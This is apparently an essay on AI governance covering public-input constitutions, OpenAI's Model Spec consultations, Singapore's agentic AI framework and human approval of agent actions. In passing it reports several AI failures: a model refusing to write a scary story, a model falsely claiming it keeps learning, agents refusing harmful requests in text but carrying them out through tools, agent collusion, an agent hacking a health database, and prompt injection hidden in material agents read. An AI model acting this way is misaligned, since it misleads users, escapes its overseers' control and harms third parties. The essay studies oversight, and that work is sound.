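Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members (slightly more in total than the 1,002 participants the paper reports). The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, or GAC. For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a random member agrees with the statement, and GAC is the product of these probabilities:

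GAC = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree that a chatbot should never refuse a question. About 72% of all participants agree, but the GAC is only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement that 86% of each group supports has a GAC of 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74.

In the experiment, a statement needed a GAC of about 0.723 to be included, so even if everyone in one group agreed, it would fail unless at least 72% of the other group did too. A "pass" counts against a statement because it isn't an "agree". The researchers set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, and not on any democratic basis. They matched that number partly because they expected their training method to work best on a similar text.

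*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because a majority could not overrule the smaller of the two groups. However, GAC protects only groups that Polis finds. A rule that harms 5% of people, spread evenly across both groups, can still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. At the same level of support, having more groups also lowers the score. With three groups, 86% support in each would give only 0.64, and the statement would fail.

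### The public constitution and its model

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training, which produced a constitution of 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, a model uses such principles to judge which of two responses is better, and training rewards responses like the ones it picks. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with the same data and settings.

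About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

The two models performed similarly on tests of capability. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 72.4% for the other model, and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 85.2%. Human raters found them about equally helpful. Their harm ratings differed by 22 Elo points, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. It's unclear which model did better, because the paper calls this score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the results table.

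The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. On political questions, neither model leaned further left or right than the other. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

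These results show that changing the constitution can change a model without making it less capable, but not that the public had to write it. Anthropic's staff might have reduced bias just as much by adding principles about disability and objectivity themselves. The experiment didn't test this because it had no second company-written constitution.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI started with an existing set of rules, its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports another exercise in August 2025, in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices, but did not comment on the Spec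 itself.

OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec's text, then compared its rankings with the participants'. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate support for the written rules, because the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

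OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. These were the outcomes for three of the proposals:

| Proposal | Outcome | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that persuasive political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted, with the existing ban on exploiting people's characteristics to manipulate them | Clarifies the existing rule |
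| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Not adopted at that stage | Agreed in principle, but safeguards needed more work |

*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the last two as rejected because of risk, but OpenAI turned down only tailored political content as a matter of policy. The adopted change didn't require OpenAI to reverse a position. OpenAI says proposals to change its highest-level rules, which developers and users can't override, are less likely to succeed.

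In January 2026, OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the data. It used the criteria that participants had written or rated for each prompt, such as "give a factual reply only". The full dataset has about 15 criteria per prompt, many of them in conflict, and a shorter version keeps up to four that are popular and compatible. In a new study with 982 people, participants preferred the response that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *CoVal* provided a way to measure models against public preferences, but gave OpenAI no new proposals to adopt or refuse.

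### Where a public decision can get lost

The loss can start with the sample. Huang and colleagues selected people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it recently. They assumed that this filter would not bias the results much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but far fewer may have met both conditions. Someone who avoids AI may still have to deal with it at work or at a public office, and probably couldn't take part. Including only Americans may also have mattered. One of the researchers' opening statements asked for respect for non-Western perspectives, but the public constitution has no such principle. Anthropic's constitution has four about people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures. OpenAI's sample was international, but everyone in it had to read English.

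Summarising the answers can then remove disagreements that a rule needs to settle. In the American experiment, one statement put the common good above individual preferences and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the constitution doesn't address the conflict. In CoVal, participants favoured both "a clear moral objection" and a neutral tone in response to a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women, but the four-item summary included neither. The summary correctly predicted the crowd's overall rankings for 76% of pairs, compared with 75% for the full list, so a good average score can hide this kind of loss.

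Turning people's wishes into rules for a model can change their meaning. One public principle became "Choose the response that is least scary". When Huang and colleagues asked for a very scary story, the public model refused, although a participant who didn't want a frightening chatbot might have been happy for it to write horror fiction. Another principle favoured the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously learning. The other model correctly said that it did not learn from new experiences. Training on a principle that expressed a wish for AI to improve had apparently led the public model to claim that it was improving, despite several principles about honesty.

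Training a model on a principle, even a well-written one, may not make the model follow it. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Researchers have since tested how well models follow companies' own rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, using models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, while GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's Spec and did worse on rules such as avoiding political manipulation. In these results the judge came from the same company as the model, which may have inflated the scores. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) uses a harder test, which breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Spec into 197, then puts models under pressure over long conversations. OpenAI has published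 its own test suite, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

Some disagreement between models reflects gaps in the rules. Researchers at Anthropic gave twelve leading models scenarios in which two values conflicted, such as social equity and business effectiveness, and found many cases where the models behaved differently. A public constitution made only of statements that nearly everyone supports is likely to leave many such gaps.

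Finally, a model that follows a rule in what it writes may still break it when it uses tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a harmful request in its text while carrying it out through a tool. They counted 219 such cases even when the prompt stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared models' answers in chat with their actions when they had tools. In the worst cases, a model took the unsafe action for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

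These studies test the step from text to action, but only for ordinary safety rules. No published study appears to have traced how a rule chosen by the public affects an agent's tool use. Huang and colleagues tested only a chatbot, and their moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. An agent with email access can report illegal activity, which makes the statement relevant to agents, but its removal left the public's view on the matter out of the constitution.

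### Rules inside and outside the model

Public input to a constitution or the Model Spec reaches an agent mainly through training. A principle such as "Choose the response that least invades privacy" might then influence how an agent writes an email, what it looks up and what it tells another agent. But Cartagena and Teixeira's results show why good behaviour in text is weak evidence of good behaviour with tools. Training can still improve behaviour in agent tasks. After finding failures in such tasks with Claude 4, Anthropic changed its safety training, and it reports substantially better alignment in its models since Claude Opus 4.5.

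A café's software could enforce privacy from outside the model by denying the agent access to customers' addresses unless there is an order to deliver. Cartagena and Teixeira tested rules that software applied while the agents ran. The rules reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden tool calls. The models therefore hadn't become more cautious, and any attempt the software failed to recognise could still do harm.

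Most of the public constitution could not be enforced through permission settings, because no setting can make an agent "most respectful" or "most creative". If the public decided that agents must ask before sharing medical records, or must not send political messages to individual voters, software could block violations. Only training can apply rules about general qualities, and only the developer can train the model. If consultations covered particular actions instead, the companies that deploy agents could also apply the answers, and an auditor could check the logs.

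Rules used in training also cover only the models trained on them. Anthropic's current constitution applies to its general-access models, and the company has said that models for the US military would not necessarily use the same one. When the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that these limits came from a contract. A public constitution for Claude would therefore have had no more force in that dispute than Anthropic's own.

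### The dispute over legitimacy

CIP argues that if generative AI will shape how people work and communicate, the public needs a say in how models behave. Huang and colleagues add that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair procedure. Each participant had an equal vote, and GAC gave the smaller group real influence over the result. These exercises also revealed preferences that developers might have missed, such as an emphasis on accessibility.

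Abiri objects that consulting people does not give them authority. Publishing rules makes a company transparent but not accountable to the people who live with those rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution for Claude, which Abiri says neither mentions the public experiment nor uses its lessons. The experiment's instructions had told participants that their rules would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". Anthropic used the full public constitution only for a research model, though in 2024 it added a principle from it about disability rights to Claude 3's constitution. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey covering several such projects, concludes that companies do not seem to have meaningfully adopted democratic governance of alignment.

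Abiri also treats the 50% overlap between the constitutions as 50% divergence, and calls the public one "democratically formed". Both descriptions are overstated. An idea that appears in only one constitution may not conflict with anything in the other, and a screened sample of a thousand people who never met is very different from a legislature. Huang and colleagues themselves avoid claiming that the result represents the will of the American public.

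The objection about power is stronger. The companies chose the questions, which covered how a chatbot should respond but not whether to build a model or whom to sell it to. They also wrote the opening statements or selected the prompts, and decided what to do with the answers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) therefore distinguishes alignment from collective control, which also depends on who takes part, when, and how their input affects the outcome. By that standard, OpenAI's participants had some influence but no control. They never saw the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether OpenAI had understood their views.

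OpenAI's refusal of tailored political content shows why a binding vote would not be a simple remedy. Participants ranked responses to individual prompts, and a message written for one voter may look harmless. The danger comes from millions of such messages, which participants were never asked to consider. OpenAI may well have been right to refuse, but it was judging its own product. An independent panel could have heard the evidence about mass targeting, questioned both sides and published a decision.

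Abiri wants public institutions to hold this authority, though he leaves their form open. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public help draft, test and revise the constitutions of state-backed models, and argues that a public mandate gives these models a legitimacy that commercial models lack. But a government, like a company, can choose the questions and ignore the answers. A company could give up some of its power without waiting for a new institution. It could commit in advance to adopting proposals that pass an agreed threshold, unless an outside panel finds a serious risk, and let participants vote on the final wording before training begins.

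## Singapore's framework for AI agents and the limits of human approval

The companies' consultations were about how a model should respond. A business that connects a model to its payment system also has to decide how much money the agent may move, who checks it and who is responsible for its mistakes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives official advice on these decisions. The digital ministry's launch statement of 22 January, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

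The framework's advice is sensible and often specific. But part of it relies on people approving an agent's riskier actions, and people do this badly when an agent asks too often.

### The framework applied to a refund agent

IMDA wrote the framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four parts cover limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, technical controls, and helping users use agents responsibly. Suppose the company that supplies the café's coffee has an agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and issues refunds.

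The supplier would start by assessing how much harm the agent could do and how likely that harm is. The agent can see customers' data and make payments, which IMDA lists among irreversible actions. It also reads messages from strangers, which may contain instructions meant to manipulate it. IMDA therefore recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires. This agent's payments might be limited to refunding the price of an order to the card that paid for it. People should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so an employee who can refund up to €100 could not authorise the agent to refund €500. The agent also needs its own identity in a central system, linked to a responsible person or department.

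One of IMDA's case studies shows how strict such limits can be. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed authorisation that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing them. A mistaken payment within the limits could still go through.

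To make people accountable, IMDA suggests that senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, and security teams look for weaknesses. Employees who use an agent have to follow the rules and report problems. If the supplier bought its agent, the contract should settle who is responsible for security and data protection. A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions and anything unusual, such as a fifth refund to one customer in a month. If no approver is available, the software should block the action.

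IMDA prefers technical controls that restrict an agent's access to instructions in a prompt. The airline experiment described earlier supports this preference, because withholding the tools worked where the prompt had failed. The supplier should test the agent's whole process, including whether it asks for approval when it should, and repeat the tests to find rare failures. It should then introduce the agent gradually, keep logs that nobody can delete, and review the system again when the model changes. In October, IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reported that the kit examines the tools agents used, the data they accessed and the decisions they made.

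Finally, customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, and which person to contact if they disagree with a decision. Employees need training, partly so they can still process refunds if the agent breaks down.

However, a contact person offers less protection than an appeal would. IMDA sets no deadline for an answer and does not ask the organisation to give reasons or correct a wrong decision. If the agent refuses the café owner a refund, the supplier could ignore her complaint and still follow this part of the framework.

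IMDA gives the example of a customer-service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent, which protects revenue, blocks refunds above a threshold. It recommends testing agents together and having them exchange structured messages, which may reveal the conflict. But the company still has to decide when a customer deserves a refund, and the framework gives customers no part in that decision.

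### Voluntary advice

Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Little is known about how many follow the framework. It contains more than a dozen case studies of what selected organisations do, but these can't show whether they do it because of the framework. Some report savings. Dayos, a software company, cut its annual licence costs by $121,000 when an agent took over its IT requests. None of the case studies gives a figure for how often a human reviewer caught an agent's mistake.

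The government may add firmer rules. Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, reports that members of parliament asked about agents in October, after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. Ministers answered that existing rules apply to agents and that they were reviewing how to strengthen those rules. The framework would offer limited protection against such an attack, because it advises organisations about the agents they deploy, and the victim does not control the attacker's agent. Ruan argues that frameworks like this one leave gaps on open networks but considers them broadly adequate for agents inside a single company.

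Other work in Singapore would check an agent's authority while it operates. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), the Monetary Authority of Singapore is working with banks and AI companies on a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building a register of public-sector agents and the officers responsible for them, but a national registry is only a possibility so far.

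### The EU's Article 14 and NIST's standards

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The supplier's refund agent would probably not count. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

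The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The American effort consists of voluntary standards and is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) lists the initiative's three areas of work as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST (2026) asked for comments on security by March and on identity and authorisation by April. In late October it was still developing its advice on identity, the subject of *Design Tenets for Agent Identity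 Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. They include checking that monitors work, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government.

Singapore's framework and Article 14 both depend on people who can judge what a system is doing and intervene. NIST's work on identity could support them by establishing which agent is asking for permission and who has the authority to grant it, but it can't establish whether that person will make a good decision.

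### How approval fails

Ben Green questioned this reliance on people before language-model agents were common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. People often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Green argued that the policies also make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and shift blame from the leaders who chose an algorithm to the staff who operate it. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would review both before an agency could adopt the algorithm.

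Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can verify when making the decision. Refund claims are easier to verify, because an employee can look up whether a parcel arrived. Human approval should therefore work better for the refund agent than for the algorithms Green studied, as long as the employee has time to check.

The number of requests can easily make it impossible to check each one properly. Suppose the agent asks for approval of 400 refunds a day, and a proper check of the order, the delivery record and the customer's photo takes three minutes. Each day's checks would take 20 hours. A single employee who works eight hours without a break has 72 seconds for each request, so either customers wait or the checks become superficial. Adding staff would solve the problem but remove much of the reason for having an agent.

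A company may not notice when its checks become superficial. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, because few rejections and fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping. These figures are useful warnings but poor measures of review quality. Suppose 20 of the 400 refunds are wrong and the employee rejects 28. She may have caught all 20 errors and rejected eight good refunds, or rejected 28 good refunds and approved all 20 errors. The rejection rate is 7% in both cases. The supplier could tell them apart by mixing in requests that it knows to be wrong and counting how many she catches.

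IMDA advises keeping approval requests short, with information about the risk, since few people will read a long log. But if the agent writes the summary, a customer who manipulates the agent may also influence what the employee reads. Separate software should therefore take the key facts, such as the amount and the delivery status, directly from the supplier's records.

Finally, the person who approves an action may be blamed for a mistake she had no power to prevent. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state in Singapore, told parliament, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." GovTech's register would help identify who answers for an agent. But suppose the supplier names the employee who has 72 seconds per refund. She can't reduce the number of requests, change the agent's limits or switch it off. The manager who can do these things should be responsible for the system, and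 the employee only for the care she takes in the time she has.

IMDA's case study of the accounting firm PwC comes closer to this. Staff review an agent's drafts, but a "use case owner" remains accountable for whether the firm should use the agent for that purpose and whether the oversight is adequate.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic has published data on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention. Users approved 93% of the requests, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. As with the refunds, this figure alone does not show how many approvals were mistakes, since most of the agent's commands may have been harmless.

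Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), which Resilient Cyber and jc-aiwiki summarise, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

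One explanation is that people learn to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, rather than approving every step. This would be encouraging, because it suggests that they stay in control even as they stop giving routine approvals.

However, part of the increase may come from users expressing the same objections in a different way. A new user who dislikes a command can reject it when the agent asks for approval. With automatic approval, the agent doesn't ask, so the user has to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early, or they may use the agent for harder work. And the figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent damage.

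Watching agents also becomes harder as they work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people will watch a screen closely for that long. These figures come from a single coding product, whose users can often read what the agent wrote and undo it, so they may not apply well to people who supervise agents handling payments or medical records.

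### Keeping approval for rare actions

Defenders of human approval can reply that its failures come mostly from overuse. If software limits what an agent can do, people need to approve only rare actions that nobody can undo, and they can supervise the rest by checking samples and stopping the agent when necessary. IMDA recommends much of this, and Dayos organises its IT requests along these lines:

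| Type of request | Share of requests | What the agent may do | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password resets, access requests | 60% | Resolve the request with the person who made it | Review a sample every two weeks |
| Account changes, failed connections between systems | 30% | Diagnose the problem and propose a solution | An engineer approves it first |
| Security changes, new software releases | 10% | Nothing | People do the work |

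The scheme reserves the engineers' attention for requests where it matters more, but this works only if the requests are sorted correctly. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again, but the impostor may have read or copied data by then. A review every two weeks could come far too late. Dayos reports no error rates, so its experience shows that a company can run such a scheme but not that the scheme is safe.

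Irreversible actions may be rare. In its study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible. If the estimate is right, a person asked to approve only those would see about one action in 125. The share will differ between jobs, though. Every payment by the refund agent could count as irreversible, so the supplier would have to use the amount to decide which payments need approval.

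Suppose the supplier requires approval only for refunds above €100, and 20 of the 400 daily refunds exceed that. At three minutes each, an employee can review them in an hour. The agent could still pay out up to €38,000 on the other 380, at €100 each, so the supplier also needs a daily limit. If these refunds average €20, they normally total €7,600, and a limit of €10,000 would leave room for a busy day. Someone could still trick the agent into paying many small false claims, but the limit would cap each day's loss.

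Interruption is less useful here than in coding, because a refund can go through before anyone has reviewed it and is hard to reverse, unlike a bot's edit on Wikipedia. The supplier could pay all refunds in one batch each evening, after an employee has checked for unusual patterns, such as many claims from one address. Customers would wait a few hours longer.

The evidence for limits, which worked in the airline experiment, is stronger than the evidence for human approval. IMDA also describes how GovTech reduced the burden on its programmers by letting coding agents run some commands in a sandbox without asking. Neither case shows that people judge better when they receive fewer requests. A direct test would plant the same errors among the risky requests, give one group of reviewers every request and another group only the risky ones, and compare how many errors each group caught.

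Software can also take over some of the checking. Tencent's coding agent lets users approve a type of command permanently, but asks again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check replaces most approval requests. Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking people, but noted in August that it would still have failed to prevent the harmful action in 11% of cases. He worries more about hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, which a dishonest customer could also use to attack the refund agent. An automated check that sometimes fails is easier to accept when the agent can lose at most €10,000 a day than when it has access to the supplier's whole bank account.

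## Design principles for joining technical and societal governance

A daily limit on the refunds an agent can issue turns a judgement about acceptable losses into a number that software can apply. Researchers have proposed general principles for connecting what people decide with what software does. Many come from studies of fisheries and irrigation systems, and few have been tested directly with AI agents. The cases support some of these principles and give reasons to doubt others.

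### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

Elinor Ostrom, who co-wrote the grammar behind the Cournot institution's rules, studied how communities share resources such as fisheries, forests and water. If everyone takes as much as they can, the resource runs out, and the usual remedies are private ownership and central control. Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere that managed without either. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, she also reports that anonymous strangers in laboratory experiments took less from a shared resource once they could talk to each other.

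Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, list eight principles that Ostrom identified in institutions that lasted. Most of them have a counterpart in Wikipedia's process for approving bots:

| Ostrom's principle | Counterpart for Wikipedia's bots |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear limits on who may use the resource | Each bot needs approval and its own account |
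| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Non-urgent bots edit slowly enough for people to review them |
| 3. People affected by the rules help to change them | Editors discuss and amend the bot policy |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to users | Volunteer editors check bots' work |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Weak: an administrator can block a bot immediately |
| 6. Fast, cheap ways to settle disputes | Appeals and reviews on a public noticeboard |
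| 7. Outside authorities don't challenge the community's right to govern itself | Volunteers decide which bots to approve |
| 8. Larger systems made of smaller local ones | Language editions approve bots themselves, with a global approval for small editions |

The fuller wording of the second principle in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* also links the labour, materials or money people put in with what they may take out. Wikipedia does something similar by making operators check their bots' trial edits and repair any damage. But Wikipedia's software also makes bad edits easy to undo, so the close match doesn't prove that the principles explain its success.

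Agents may also respond to these principles differently from people. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for an economy of agents, summarises the evidence. In Ostrom's experiments, groups of people achieved 37% of the best possible result without communication and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and set their own sanctions. When Dante repeated the experiment with language models in 2025, agreements backed by sanctions also achieved 100%, but communication alone failed. People also comply more with rules they made themselves than with identical rules imposed on them. The comparison of voted and searched rules could not test whether this is true of agents, because the two sets of rules were different.

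### A principle written as a program

Pitt and colleagues translated six of the eight principles into the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true after a series of events. A simplified rule for graduated sanctions shows the idea. Suppose ten cafés in the buying cooperative share 200 kilograms of discounted coffee a week, and each café's agent may take 20. The rule has four conditions:

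- Agent *b* reports at time *t* that agent *a* took *r* kilograms.
- Agent *b* holds the role of monitor at time *t*.
- Agent *a*'s allocation is *m* kilograms, and *r* > *m*.
- Agent *a*'s sanction level is *k*.

If all four hold, *a*'s sanction level becomes *k* + 1 from then on. An agent that takes 25 kilograms moves from level 0 to level 1, which might mean a warning. If it does so again, it moves to level 2 and might lose the next week's allocation.

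Pitt and colleagues distinguish what an agent is physically able to do, what it has permission to do, and what it has the institutional power to do. The first agent was able to take 25 kilograms but had no permission. Any agent is able to send a report, but only the monitor has the institutional power to trigger a sanction by sending one.

Software can apply this rule exactly, but it can't verify that the monitor weighed the coffee correctly or that 20 kilograms is a sensible share. Pitt and colleagues conclude from their simulations that the principles are necessary and sufficient for self-organising software institutions to last. That conclusion applies to the kinds of agents and resources they simulated, which did not include language models.

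### Proposals for connecting the levels

Iyad Rahwan made an early case for connecting public decisions to software. In *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), he called for ways to "program, debug, and monitor the algorithmic social contract between humans and governance algorithms". In an example of such a contract from the review *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), the people affected would negotiate and vote on whether self-driving cars should have a feature that makes pedestrians safer but passengers less safe. The consultations by Anthropic and OpenAI took only the first of Rahwan's three steps. Participants helped to program a model, but had no way to debug a principle that made it refuse to write a scary story.

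*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that general intelligence first appears in groups of specialised agents instead of a single system. It proposes that these agents trade in "sandbox economies" with market rules, audits, reputations and human oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) identifies permeability, or how open such an economy is to the human one, as the main thing designers can control. The paper expects a vast and open agent economy to emerge if no one deliberately chooses how open it should be. Copperhollow was completely closed, while OpenClaw's agents can act anywhere their owners have accounts. Closing an economy makes it safer but prevents agents from doing tasks that require the outside world, such as buying coffee for a café.

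Pierucci and colleagues set out four principles for Institutional AI. An institution should have as few parts as possible, work with any kind of agent, carry over to different domains, and let people verify each part. In their terms, a prompt-only constitution contains norms, which state what an agent should do and become rules when they gain an "or else", a consequence for breaking them. The Cournot experiment covered only one domain, so it could not test whether the design carries over to others. It gives some evidence that the design works with any kind of agent, since collusion fell in all six configurations. But Chen's elimination game showed that the same rule can affect models differently.

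Pierucci and colleagues also argue that institutions are easier to verify than agents as the number of agents grows. Among 1,000 agents, 499,500 pairs might behave badly together, whereas a designer has to check the governance graph only once. However, part of that check is whether sanctions exceed the gain from breaking the rules, and their general condition considers only one agent deviating while the rest comply. In the Cournot market, neither firm gains by departing from competition alone, so even a tiny fine would satisfy the condition, yet both gain if they divide the market together. The companion experiment avoided this problem by using the gain from collusion instead. With 1,000 agents, a designer would have to consider every group that could profit by acting together, and there are far more possible groups than pairs.

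*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) describes governance as a feedback loop with six layers. The first turns social values into measurable limits, and the second predicts how the system will affect people and institutions. The next two build safeguards into the software and help users decide when to rely on it. The fifth audits the system in use and sends alerts to the sixth, where a governance board and representatives of affected groups can change the limits. Software makes quick corrections, such as sending uncertain cases to a person, while the board makes slower ones, such as ordering a return to an earlier model. Each correction should be the smallest that brings the system back within its limits.

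Basir has no reference implementation yet. Such a loop would also fail if it relied on the wrong signal. In Copperhollow, for example, the health indicator improved while the tribunal accused more innocent people.

Ruan and Zhang divide power among agents, software and people. Agents write the rules for their joint work, software carries them out, and people judge disputes. A proposal needs five sponsors and a ranked vote in which at least 60% of agents take part. Software then rejects it if it conflicts with a constitution that people wrote. The rules run as programs on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls.

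When Ruan and Zhang published the design in April 2026, the main experiment was still running. It has 200 agents and 200 rounds, with a crisis halfway through in which 15 hostile agents join, 20 reputable ones leave and one finished project fails an audit. Its four configurations add Ostrom's principles in steps. But the third adds collective choice, protection from outside interference and rules that fit local conditions together, so an improvement at that step would not show which one helped.

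The five-layer social harness for scheduling agents and the Parsons-based checklist of sixteen institutions for OpenClaw share a general aim, which Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) apply to copyright in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*. Under their proposal, creators' agents would negotiate licences within a legal baseline, technical protocols would apply the terms, and an overseer would watch the market for problems such as collusion.

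### Turning a social rule into a checkable condition

All these proposals need some rules that software can check. Basir's main example is fairness in hospital triage, where software helps staff decide which patients to see first. Part of fairness is that the software should not overlook serious illness more often in one group than in another. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of seriously ill patients it overlooks, so the condition for groups A and B is:

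|FNR(A) − FNR(B)| ≤ ε

Suppose the software overlooks 4% of seriously ill patients in group A and 9% in group B, and the hospital has set ε at 3 percentage points. The gap of 5 points exceeds the limit. But the software could meet the limit by getting worse for group A, so that it overlooked 9% in both groups. The hospital therefore also needs to limit the share of seriously ill patients overlooked in each group.

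A rule with a clear legal meaning can still be hard to translate into software. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) turns data-protection rules into yes-or-no tests for a shared knowledge base. For example, before the software notifies an agent of new material, it checks whether the contributor has opted out of marketing or AI training. In a simulation with 93 subscriptions, 78 of 158 notifications would have broken a restriction, and the tests blocked all 78.

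Johnson notes that this works only if agents declare their purposes truthfully. Even if they do, the test for the marketing opt-out excludes only agents that declare a marketing purpose. Agents can also declare a scientific or mixed purpose, so one that truthfully declares a mixed purpose would get through. The evaluation could not reveal this gap because it used the same tests to decide which notifications were violations.

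The cases suggest that rules translate best when they require a single visible action, such as contributing 10 tokens or waiting for a yes before changing a booking. The Cournot market's rule that firms must choose independently was much harder to translate, and the Oracle could check it only indirectly.

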